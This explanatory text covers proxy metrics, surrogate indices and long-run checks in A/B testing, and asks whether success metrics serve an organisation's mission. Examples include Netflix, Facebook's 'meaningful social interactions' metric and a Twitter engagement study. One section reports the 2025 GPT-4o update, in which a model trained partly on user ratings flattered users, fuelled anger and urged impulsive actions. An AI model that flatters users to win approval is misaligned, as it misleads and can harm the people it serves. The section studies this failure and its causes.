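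This makes sensitivity important for guardrails too. If the site used confirmed hires as a guardrail with a tight margin, almost every test would be inconclusive. Employers' replies are a more practical choice, although a test that passes on replies could still reduce hires.

### Checks by user segment

An average can hide opposite effects on different groups. A new ranking might raise applications from people who visit once a month and reduce them among people who search every day. If the daily users account for most hires, hires could fall even though total applications rose.

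Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes a score for proxies that includes such a check. For a set of past tests, the score is

$$R=0.6\,C+0.2\,D+0.2\,(1-F) .$$

$C$ is the correlation between the proxy and long-term effects, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. $D$ is the share of tests in which the two effects have the same sign. $F$, the fragility rate, is the share of user segments in which the proxy effect has the opposite sign to the overall long-term effect. A perfect proxy scores 1.

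Amudala tested the score on 50 simulated A/B tests made from an advertising trial by the company Criteo and 30 made from KuaiRec, the video dataset described earlier. The leading proxy, a measure of early engagement, got these results:

| | Criteo | KuaiRec |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled correlation, $C$ | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Same sign, $D$ | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Fragility rate, $F$ | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Score, $R$ | 0.80 | 0.62 |

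Launching whenever this proxy rose gave the same decision as the long-term outcome in an average of about 98% of tests. Always launching would have done exactly as well, because the long-term outcome favoured launching in all 50 Criteo tests and 29 of the 30 KuaiRec tests. Ranking the proxies by correlation alone also selected the same proxy and led to the same decisions.

The Criteo correlation also can't show whether the proxy would identify a good change among different ones, because all 50 tests are random pieces of one trial with the same treatment. The true effects are essentially the same in each test, so the correlation between estimated effects must come almost entirely from noise that the two metrics share, as it does in placebo tests. Amudala acknowledges that simulated tests of this kind lack the variety of real ones.

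The paper also gives the rate of video rebuffering as an example of a bad proxy, with a score of 0.35 on Criteo. But this metric had the wrong sign in every test, so reversing it would give the right direction every time and raise its score to 0.65, equal to that of early watch time. The wide gap between good and bad proxies, which Amudala counts as an advantage of the score, is therefore partly due to the choice of sign.

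The fragility rate compares the proxy effect in one segment with the long-term effect on everyone, so it can count a correct warning as a failure. If a change helps most users but harms daily users, a proxy that falls among daily users correctly reflects the harm, but the formula marks that segment as fragile. Comparing the proxy with the long-term outcome in the same segment would be more informative, if the segment has enough users to measure that outcome.

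Small segments can also show effects with the wrong sign by chance, and Amudala's method does not correct for the number of segments. Even with a significance test for each, a team that checks 12 independent segments at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. The job site should choose a few segments before the test, such as new visitors, daily users and people looking for part-time work, and use a stricter significance threshold for each. If the new version appears to harm one segment, the site can run a follow-up test on that segment to check whether the harm is real before giving those users the new version.

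## Checking short-run results against long-run outcomes

Blending a proxy metric with the north star metric, as in the previous section, only helps if the team can observe the north star during the test. Many outcomes arrive too late for that. A company may judge itself by how many people still use its product after a year, but experiments usually last between three days and three months, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, so they can't keep each one open for several quarters.

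Companies work on two timescales. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes team goals measured over six to 12 months, alongside much shorter launch tests. For the longer measurement, a company keeps a random group of users, called a holdout, on the old version. When companies use the short tests to decide what to launch, they assume that short-run and long-run effects agree.

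### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure tumour size because survival takes years to observe. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for such substitutes, so that a test for an effect on the quick measurement would also be a valid test for an effect on the slow outcome. Write $W$ for the version a person gets, $S$ for the short-run measurements and $Y$ for the long-run outcome. The criterion is

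$$W \perp Y \mid S ,$$

which means that among people with the same $S$, knowing which version they got gives no further information about $Y$. At the job site, users who behaved identically in the first week would need to have the same later prospects under either version.

The criterion fails if the new version affects the outcome in a way that $S$ doesn't capture. For example, smaller school classes may raise later earnings through social skills that test scores don't measure. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) points out that an unrecorded cause of both $S$ and $Y$ also makes the criterion fail, even if $S$ captures the whole effect.

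Either failure can lead to the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves a short-run metric but worsens the long-run outcome that normally correlates with it. Suppose the job site starts sending more email alerts, most of them useless. The short-run metric is the share of users who open an alert in the first week, and the outcome is the share still active after six months. Half the users are keen and half are casual, but the site can't tell them apart. Opening an alert reduces a keen user's chance of staying from 50% to 40%, and a casual user's from 10% to 5%.

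| | Current alerts | More alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Keen users who open an alert | 400 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Casual users who open an alert | 100 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| All users who open an alert | 50% | 65% |
| Openers still active after six months | 33% | 29% |
| Non-openers still active after six months | 18% | 16% |
| All users still active after six months | 25.5% | 24.5% |

In both groups, openers are almost twice as likely to stay as non-openers, because most keen users open alerts and most casual users are slower to. Sending more alerts raises the opening rate by 15 points but lowers retention by 1 point, even though an analyst would reasonably take opening an alert as a good sign. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns of the same pattern on platforms, where hidden differences between users can make short-term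 engagement rise while long-term retention falls.

### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-run metrics into one prediction of the long-run outcome. The team needs an experiment that records the short-run metrics, and historical data that record both those metrics and the outcome. The historical data don't have to come from an experiment. The method has three steps:

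1. Use the historical data to fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome from the short-run metrics and from facts known before the test, such as the age of each account.
2. Apply the model to every user in the experiment. Each user's predicted outcome is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average prediction under the old version from the average under the new one.

If the model is linear and assignment is random, the estimate can be as simple as

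$$\hat\tau=\sum_k \hat\gamma_k\,\big(\bar S_{k,\text{new}}-\bar S_{k,\text{old}}\big),$$

where $\hat\gamma_k$ is the model's coefficient for metric $k$ and the bracket is the treatment effect on that metric. With historical data from the current alerts, the coefficient for opening an alert is $0.33-0.18=0.15$. The effect on openings is also 0.15, so the index predicts a gain of 2.25 points in retention. The true effect is a loss of 1 point.

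The method is valid under three assumptions. The first, which Athey and colleagues call unconfoundedness, is that the two groups are alike apart from the version, after adjusting for facts known beforehand. Random assignment ensures this, but letting users choose the new version would violate it. The second is Prentice's criterion, after the same adjustment. If the job site could record which users are keen and include this in the model, the criterion would hold in the alert example and the index would give the correct loss of 1 point.

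The third assumption, comparability, is that short-run results predict long-run outcomes in the same way in the historical data and in the experiment. Athey and colleagues use the clickbait problem from the previous section as an example. A model based on clicks on informative advertisements will overestimate the sales from a clickbait advertisement. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the model would probably reduce the error, because people who were tricked into clicking tend to leave quickly.

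Athey and colleagues also derive how much error each failure causes. With random assignment to two equal groups and no other variables, their result becomes

$$\text{true effect}-\text{index effect}=\mathbb E\big[4\rho(1-\rho)\,d\big]+\mathbb E\big[(4\rho-2)\,g\big].$$

The three quantities on the right all depend on the short-run result. Among users with a given result, $\rho$ is the share who got the new version, $d$ is the difference in long-run outcomes between the new and old versions, and $g$ is the difference between the average long-run outcome in the experiment and the historical prediction. In the alert example, the first term is −3.07 points and the second is −0.18, so nearly all the error comes from the failure of Prentice's criterion. The second term stays small if the change hardly affects the short-run metrics, because $\rho$ is then close to one half.

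A team can't calculate this error while the outcome is missing from the experiment. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions together have no testable implications when the two datasets are separate. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a method for cases with hidden common causes, but a team still needs long-run results to check the predictions.

A permanent product change, such as a new ranking, continues to affect users after the test ends, so first-week behaviour can't normally capture its whole effect. Sigerson and colleagues note that this violates the classical assumptions by definition. Some methods add assumptions about how effects develop over time, for example that what happens next depends only on a user's current state.

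### A nine-year check

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial had followed participants for 36 quarters. They used one site, Riverside, as the experiment and set aside its long-run outcomes. For historical data, they used 13,725 people at three other sites and left out the records of who had joined the programme. In Riverside, the programme's true effect was to raise average employment by 6.4 percentage points over the 36 quarters.

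| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The effect faded over time, so extending the six-quarter average to nine years would have given an estimate almost twice the true effect. The index came much closer with the same data. But with only one quarter of data, its estimate was less than a fifth of the true effect, and the researchers needed the long-run results to know that six quarters were enough.

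The researchers also used those results to test the assumptions. Among people with the same background and short-run results, employment was still 5.2 points higher in the programme than in the control group when the short-run data covered one quarter, but only 0.4 points higher when they covered six. Comparability failed its statistical test at six quarters, although the index was still accurate. If the researchers had dropped Prentice's criterion and kept the other assumptions, the same six quarters of data would have been consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. The estimate's accuracy therefore depended heavily on an assumption that the short-run data couldn't support.

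The index also performed well in a business study, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020). Its estimates after the first month were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. A targeting policy chosen to maximise revenue over one to six months did not detectably improve on the existing policy.

### Two-week and two-month decisions at Netflix

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, checked launch decisions on 1,098 treatment arms from 200 Netflix tests of personalisation algorithms. They used each user's daily outcomes from the first 14 days to predict the average of that outcome over 63 days, then compared the conclusions from these predictions with those from the full 63 days of data.

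The two-week index and the 63-day results agreed in about 95% of cases. Of the versions that qualified for launch under the index, 79% had a significantly positive effect at 63 days (its precision). The index identified 65% of all versions with such an effect (its recall). No version that qualified had a significantly negative measured effect at 63 days.

The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so a team that called every result insignificant would have agreed with them 79% of the time. The published figures also conflict slightly. Zhang and colleagues report that about 86.5% of the index results were not significant. If all these percentages cover the same arms, the two methods must disagree on at least 7.5% of them, so they can agree on at most 92.5%.

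Precision and recall are more informative about launch decisions, but overlap between the two measurements also raises both scores. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day outcome, and both measurements come from the same users, so they share noise. But the 63-day results are also noisy, and some of the disagreements may be errors in those results.

Zhang and colleagues argue that 65% recall is acceptable if shorter tests let the team try more ideas. The team would need about 54% more tests to get the same gains, but shortening tests from two months to two weeks could increase testing capacity by up to 300%. Like the earlier advice to run more, smaller tests, this argument assumes that the additional ideas are equally good. It also assumes that effects add up, and it counts only effects within 63 days.

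### The short-run version of the outcome

Most participants in the 2026 workshop thought that long-run effects seldom have the opposite sign to short-run effects. They also found it hard to beat the simplest predictor, the short-run effect on the outcome itself. For example, a team interested in daily users after six months would look at daily users in the first week. Participants generally judged a predictor by whether it led to the same decision as the long-run effect would, which is easier than predicting the effect's size.

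Simple predictors are also easier to explain. When an index moves, managers want to know why, and the reason may be hard to find in a model with dozens of inputs. But some outcomes have no useful short-run version. A test of less than a month can't measure monthly active users directly, and rare, one-time events, such as travel bookings or hires on the job site, give too little data.

Effects can also change size without changing sign. Workshop participants reported that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users can take about a month to reach half its long-run size. If the effect follows an exponential curve from zero, it reaches only 15% of that size by day 7, 28% by day 14 and 88% after three months. At Pinterest, by contrast, a badge feature raised daily active users by 7% soon after the experiment started, but by only 2.5% later. That drop could affect the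 launch decision if the feature is expensive to run.

### When the direction changed

The clearest reversals in public evidence involve content quality and notifications.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent was above the control group's after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking | Impressions were up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
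| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered by three months and rose relative to a holdout |

A team that relied on early usage figures would have chosen the wrong version in all three cases. In the second case, the terms against clickbait and "ad farms" mattered most. Cunningham and colleagues report the size of the early effects in the last two cases but only the direction of the later effects, so it isn't clear how much harm the wrong decisions would have done.

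Bing's researchers deliberately made search results less relevant and found that people worked harder to refine their queries but gradually came back less often. This fits the earlier prediction that users affected by Bing's search bug would eventually leave.

Most of the evidence on advertising concerns effects that keep growing. Google ran long experiments on ad load, the amount of advertising users see, to study how people learn to ignore or notice ads. The learned effects rose steeply at first and then levelled off, but in mobile tests they were still increasing after many weeks. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of ad load after one year could be more than twice those at two months.

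Pandora's 21-month experiment also tested whether observational data could replace a long trial. The researchers compared the experimental results with estimates from several statistical methods, including some with detailed controls for differences between users. Sigerson and colleagues report that these estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. This is direct evidence against trusting a surrogate index just because its historical model includes many variables.

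Pricing tests can mislead for a simpler reason, which is that a shop can sell each item only once. *Measuring Opportunity Cost with Stock Lifetime Value* (Decrouez, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes how discounts at Zalando can raise immediate revenue by selling stock that would have earned more later. Suppose a shop can sell 100 coats this month at €20 profit each, or 150 at €15 profit each with a discount. The discount raises this month's profit from €2,000 to €2,250. But if the other 50 coats would have sold next month at €12 profit each, the shop would have made €2,600 in total without the discount. Zalando's metric subtracts the expected future profit on the stock sold during a test, and the company has checked it against outcomes over 18 months.

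### How far to trust "reversals are rare"

The workshop's judgement is based on wide experience, and some published results support it. In 2012, Microsoft researchers reported that they had found no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. But they would not have counted a real reversal if either the early or the late effect was too small to reach significance.

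Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce. They point out that reversals are more interesting to publish, which makes them look more common than they are. But selection also affects which tests companies keep running. Teams usually stop ordinary experiments with very large effects in either direction, and are especially quick to stop ones that look bad. They tend to reserve long holdouts for the most important changes. The remaining tests therefore provide little evidence about changes that looked bad early and might have recovered, as the Facebook notification change did.

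The Netflix study also couldn't have detected a reversal that took longer than 63 days, and Facebook's quality experiment still showed higher activity after a month. A few long tests are weak evidence that reversals are rare. Even if 20 such tests were a random sample and none showed a reversal, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

A team can reasonably expect the short-run and long-run effects of an ordinary ranking change to have the same sign, but this expectation is unreliable for changes in notifications, content quality, advertising or pricing. A recommendation team may work on these much more often than the average team, so it should use the rate at which the sign reverses for its own kind of change, if it has that figure.

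### When a team targets the short-run metric

A short-run metric that predicted the outcome well in past tests can stop predicting it once teams try to raise the metric. In the workshop paper's example, engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60 until a team starts sending a notification every seven days.

Suppose in the job site's past tests, each additional point in the share of users active on day 7 came with an additional half point on day 60, because better vacancies gave people a reason to return. The notification raises the day-7 share from 20% to 24%, so the past relationship predicts a gain of 2 points on day 60. But the notification doesn't improve the vacancies, and day 60 falls between the notifications on days 56 and 63. The true gain might be zero, or negative if annoyed users block all messages from the site.

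The historical relationship between day-7 activity and the long-run outcome was correct for the changes that produced it. The notification gave people a different reason to visit, so day-7 activity no longer predicted the long-run outcome in the same way. This violates Prentice's criterion, because users with the same day-7 result now have different prospects depending on the version they saw. The problem is easy to miss because the short-run metric still rises as planned.

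The site could count only visits that users start themselves, which would remove this loophole. It should also not assume that a relationship learned from one type of change holds for another. Workshop participants generally thought that an index works well only for experiments of the same class, and that it can become outdated even for those. Checking a metric against old tests can't reveal the problem if those tests ran before the team started targeting the metric.

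### Keeping a few long tests

The job site can check its short-run decisions by keeping a small number of tests open after launch:

1. Each quarter, choose a few ordinary launches at random, and add launches of types with known reversals, such as notifications. Also continue some tests that were inconclusive but showed no sign of harm. Without these, the site can't learn how many good versions its launch rule rejects.
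2. Keep a random group of users on the old version for six to 12 months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point fall in retention from about 25%, this group needs roughly 15,000 users if a much larger group gets the new version. Give any other product updates to both groups, or the test will end up measuring several changes at once.
3. Before the long-run results arrive, write down the two-week decision and the predicted long-run effect. Make one prediction from the short-run version of the outcome and another from the index, if the site uses one.
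4. Compare the groups after one, three, six and 12 months, including everyone originally assigned. Users who stopped visiting must stay in the analysis, because leaving may be an effect of the new version.
5. Test Prentice's criterion by comparing long-run outcomes between versions among users with similar short-run results. A clear difference means that the short-run metrics are missing something or that a hidden cause affects both.
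6. For each type of change, count how often the two-week and long-run decisions agree, and calculate precision and recall. Compare the agreement with that of a simple rule, such as never launching.

To compare the sizes of short-run and long-run effects, the site should estimate each from a different random half of the users, which removes the shared noise described in the previous section. It can also use the completed tests to compare whole launch rules. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* describes how Netflix did this with 123 past tests, chosen because they resembled the future tests the rule would decide. Netflix then adopted a new proxy metric and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of publication.

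Long tests have drawbacks, including the work of maintaining two versions and the benefits that holdout users miss. Workshop participants thought that even a few were often worth running. A few can reveal a serious problem, but learning an index entirely from experiments takes at least as many long tests as the index has component metrics, and usually more.

The site should use these results in later decisions. If effects of one type usually keep their sign but shrink by half, the site can halve its short-run estimates for that type before weighing them against costs. If some of the effects reverse, it should treat new launches of that type as provisional and keep the old version available until the long-run results arrive.

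## Judging whether the success metric serves the mission

An organisation can run a long test to see whether an early metric predicts a later one, because both are numbers. It can't test in the same way whether its success metric serves its mission, because it states the mission in words and someone has to decide what would count as achieving it.

### Why this link differs from the others

People who share a mission can disagree about what it requires, even when they accept the same evidence. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised experiment in which some Facebook users deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Deactivation raised their well-being and reduced political polarisation, but it also left them knowing less about the news. Whether Facebook was serving these users well depends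 partly on how much news knowledge is worth compared with well-being. A larger experiment would measure both effects more precisely, but it would not settle how to weigh them.

The people who judge success may have a stake in the metric. A team gets credit for meeting its target, so it has little reason to ask whether the target was right. A metric or method can also become too well established to question. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee asked whether ranking the feed was good at all. The employee thought it probably was, but wrote that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous".

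### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes highly rated responses more likely. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It did not measure how much each change contributed.

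Before the launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and began the launch on April 24th. By April 27th it could see the behaviour was wrong, and the next day it started restoring the earlier version.

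The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the metrics it examines in such tests, and it had used the same kind of rating to train this update. A model that has learned to get high ratings will do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers don't help anyone.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That would help with flattery that users tire of, as in the long-run reversals in the previous section, but not with flattery they go on enjoying. The later account goes further and commits OpenAI to blocking launches over behaviour problems based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good.

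### "Meaningful social interactions" at Facebook

Facebook's case is more troubling because the company had chosen its metric with the mission in mind. In January 2018, Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that Facebook's purpose was to bring people closer together, and announced that the feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, especially among friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, changed his product teams' goal from relevant content to "meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable.

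According to internal documents that Metz describes in CNN Business, Facebook drew up the new metric quickly after comments, likes and reshares fell in 2017. The metric was therefore supposed to revive activity as well as serve the mission.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to report the points Facebook assigned to each interaction.

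| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before that adjustment, a friend's good news with 100 likes and two significant comments would earn 160 points. A provocative post with 20 likes and ten significant comments would earn 320, even if every comment was an insult.

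The chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed complained about this in autumn 2018. A BuzzFeed post about things that white people are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the company's videos and articles on animals had trouble getting noticed. BuzzFeed had a stake in the matter because it depended on Facebook for traffic, but Facebook's own data scientists took up the complaint in a memo.

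The change worked by the company's main measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. In 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish political party's social media team had, by its own estimate, gone from 50% negative posts to 80% because of the change. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

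The direct effects on users look smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal survey of 100,000 people in 2018, which found no difference in well-being between users with the new ranking and users who had kept the old one for six months. If the two groups were the same size, the survey had a good chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.02 standard deviations, so a large average effect on well-being is unlikely. In another comparison, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5% higher with the new ranking.

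Neither comparison could detect the harm the parties described. When a party posts more attacks, users in both groups can see them, so much of the harm doesn't show up in the difference between the groups' averages. The parties' own accounts don't settle the matter either, since the parties may be blaming Facebook for choices they would have made anyway. A Facebook spokesman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. A former employee also warned, in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, that outsiders can easily misread the leaked posts.

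The records are clearer about a fix that staff proposed, which removed a boost for posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Early tests on civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. The team's leader, Anna Stepanov, then proposed extending the change to other topics. She recorded that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the metric. Facebook had introduced the metric to serve its mission, but protecting it now limited what staff could do about the harm they believed it was causing.

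In 2021 Facebook began expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) also lists later reductions in how often civic content appeared.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Engagement can also differ from what users say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured this difference on Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users in February 2023, without assigning anyone to a different feed. One set was the first ten tweets in the user's engagement-ranked feed, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw both sets in a single shuffled list and said, for each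 tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with recent tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

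If preferences followed a bell curve, users would prefer a random tweet from the engagement feed to a random recent one about 52% of the time, and about 45% of the time among political tweets. But Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. A product team looking only at usage would have considered the ranking a clear success and missed how little users preferred it.

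Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets that the user most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but hostility fell mainly because users had rejected attacks on their own side. Attacks on their opponents remained about as common. The feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side. If a platform's mission includes exposing people to opposing views, giving users what they ask for could work against that part of the mission. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets largely avoided the problem.

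The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the third feed could draw on only about 20 tweets per user. The study also describes reactions to single tweets. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on users' political polarisation over periods of up to three months.

### Surveys and quality ratings as ranking signals

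Platforms have tried to narrow this difference by asking users about individual posts and ranking on the answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues already used such surveys. Platforms can survey a random sample of users, whereas most engagement often comes from a small minority.

Few posts get a survey answer, so platforms train a model to predict the answers for the rest. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If scores are normally distributed, showing only the tenth of posts with the highest predictions would raise the average answer by about 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 for perfect predictions. Such predictions are useful across millions of posts but unreliable for any one of them. Accuracy can also vary by topic, so a model that works well for posts about cats may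 work badly for posts about politics.

Even weak predictions can help. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predictions of whether users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Survey answers depend heavily on the question. Workshop participants found that asking users whether a post angered them often gave significantly different results from asking whether it would anger people in general. On five-point scales, nearly everyone answers 4 or 5, which may be why one YouTube survey offered four positive options and only one negative one. A company can also choose a question because it produces the answers the company wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A question chosen for that reason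 can't test whether those measures were right.

Quality ratings have a related bias, because they apply the raters' definition of quality. Paid raters, or a model trained on their judgements, can score posts that no user has assessed, but they give each post the same score for every viewer. A rater may see a harmless joke where the recipient sees harassment from a former partner. Users' reports and blocks reflect more of that context, but most such controls are used by only a few percent of users, some of whom use them to attack people they disagree with.

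Surveys of overall well-being measure something closer to most missions, but they rarely give a clear result. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move these measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,300 answers per group. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change. Questions about a specific experience, such as unwanted contact from strangers, are therefore more useful for most decisions.

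A survey also loses value as a check once its answers enter the ranking formula or the training reward, as thumbs ratings did for GPT-4o. A measure becomes less reliable when people target it, which is known as Goodhart's law. A platform that ranks on one survey question should reserve a different question for evaluation.

### How rewards draw effort from unmeasured work

A bonus tied to the metric can widen the gap between metric and mission, even if everyone is honest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Its example is teachers, whose pupils' test scores measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking.

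Suppose an engineer at the job site has two tasks. One is raising applications, which the site measures, and the other is checking that recommended vacancies suit the people who see them, which it doesn't. The engineer will work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how they are split. If the engineer spends $t_1$ hours on applications and $t_2$ on checking, the value to the site is $\sqrt{t_1t_2}$, so either task is worthless without the other.

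| | Fixed wage | Bonus for applications |
|---|---|---|
| Hours raising applications | 20 | 45 |
| Hours checking suitability | 20 | 0 |
| Value to the site | 20 | 0 |

On a fixed wage, the engineer is willing to split the time as the site asks. With a bonus, each hour moved from checking to applications earns more money for no extra effort, so the engineer moves all of them. The engineer also works five more hours, but the site gets nothing of value. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential and the two tasks compete for effort in this way, the best contract that pays a fixed wage plus a share of measured output sets that share to zero, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

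Usually the tasks compete less directly. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and let $k$ be the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. Their formula for the best bonus rate is then

$$\alpha=\frac{B_1-kB_2}{1+r\sigma^2D},$$

where $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measurement, and $D$ describes how quickly extra measured effort becomes costly to the worker. With a perfect measurement, $\sigma^2=0$ and the bonus is simply $B_1-kB_2$. If both kinds of effort are worth 1 and $k=0.5$, the best rate is 0.5. If unmeasured effort is worth 2, the best rate is zero, even though the measurement contains no error. If the tasks support each other, $k$ is negative and the employer should offer a stronger bonus.

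A more precise application count would therefore not solve the job site's problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest separating the tasks, so that one person does the easily measured work and another does the rest. The site could pay the people who check vacancies a fixed wage and keep their work apart from the team with the application target. The theory fits some common arrangements, such as those in fast food. Chains typically gave the managers of their own restaurants no explicit bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees, who own the long-term value of their outlets, kept at least 90% of sales.

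The model assumes an employer who wants the unmeasured work done and controls the rewards. If the job site's executives are also paid according to the number of applications, nobody in the company has a reason to weaken the bonus.

### A problem of measurement or of authority

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) says that getting one person to act for another is difficult because their preferences differ and performance is hard to measure. People who study the gap between metrics and missions disagree about which of these problems matters more.

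The case for treating it as a measurement problem is that better metrics, such as quality signals and surveys, have reduced some of the harms of ranking by engagement. Cameron and colleagues report that Facebook's documents include plans to remove bullying and "engagement bait" from its count of meaningful interactions, and OpenAI has said it will add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. There is also theoretical support in Holmström's lecture, which explains that any information about what a worker did is useful in setting rewards, so even a noisy survey deserves some weight. On this view, the organisation can learn from each failure what to measure next.

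The opposing case is that the organisations already had warnings when they made the key decisions. OpenAI had heard its testers' doubts, and Facebook had tests showing that its fix reduced false content. Zuckerberg could not have learned from any metric how much engagement to give up for less misinformation. The company also controls which questions its researchers pursue. Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025) reports that court documents describe a 2020 study in which people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Participants knew they had left, so their expectations may explain part of the result, but Allcott and colleagues' experiment found effects in the same direction. The Shorenstein Center's *Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative (DIGI)* concludes that companies have the data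 and expertise to find such problems, while outside regulators can hold them to account.

The measurement view fits GPT-4o better. OpenAI had no figure for sycophancy, and a clear figure might well have changed its decision, since the company reversed the launch within days of seeing the problem. The authority view fits Facebook's refusal to extend the fix, because the dispute was about a trade-off that both sides could see. An organisation can tell which problem it has by asking whether the person in charge would have decided differently with the missing number. If not, another metric will not help. But outside authority also depends on measurement, because a regulator without access to a company's tests has little evidence except complaints.

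### Turning the mission into claims that could be false

A mission cited alone may be too vague to constrain a team. "Bringing people closer" could justify counting comments, banning strangers or closing the site. A team that tests more specific claims could also choose ones it knows will pass. But the examples suggest that vagueness is often not the obstacle. Zuckerberg's statement that people would find their time more valuable was specific enough to test by survey, and the results in summer 2018 were unfavourable. OpenAI's Model Spec named the fault that the company's launch process missed. Neither company had agreed beforehand what such evidence would change.

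A team can reach that agreement in four steps:

1. Restate the mission as a few claims about this launch that could turn out false. People outside the team should help choose them.
2. Name the people who could be worse off while the metric rises, including people who don't use the product.
3. For each claim, choose evidence that doesn't enter the metric, the training data or the ranking formula.
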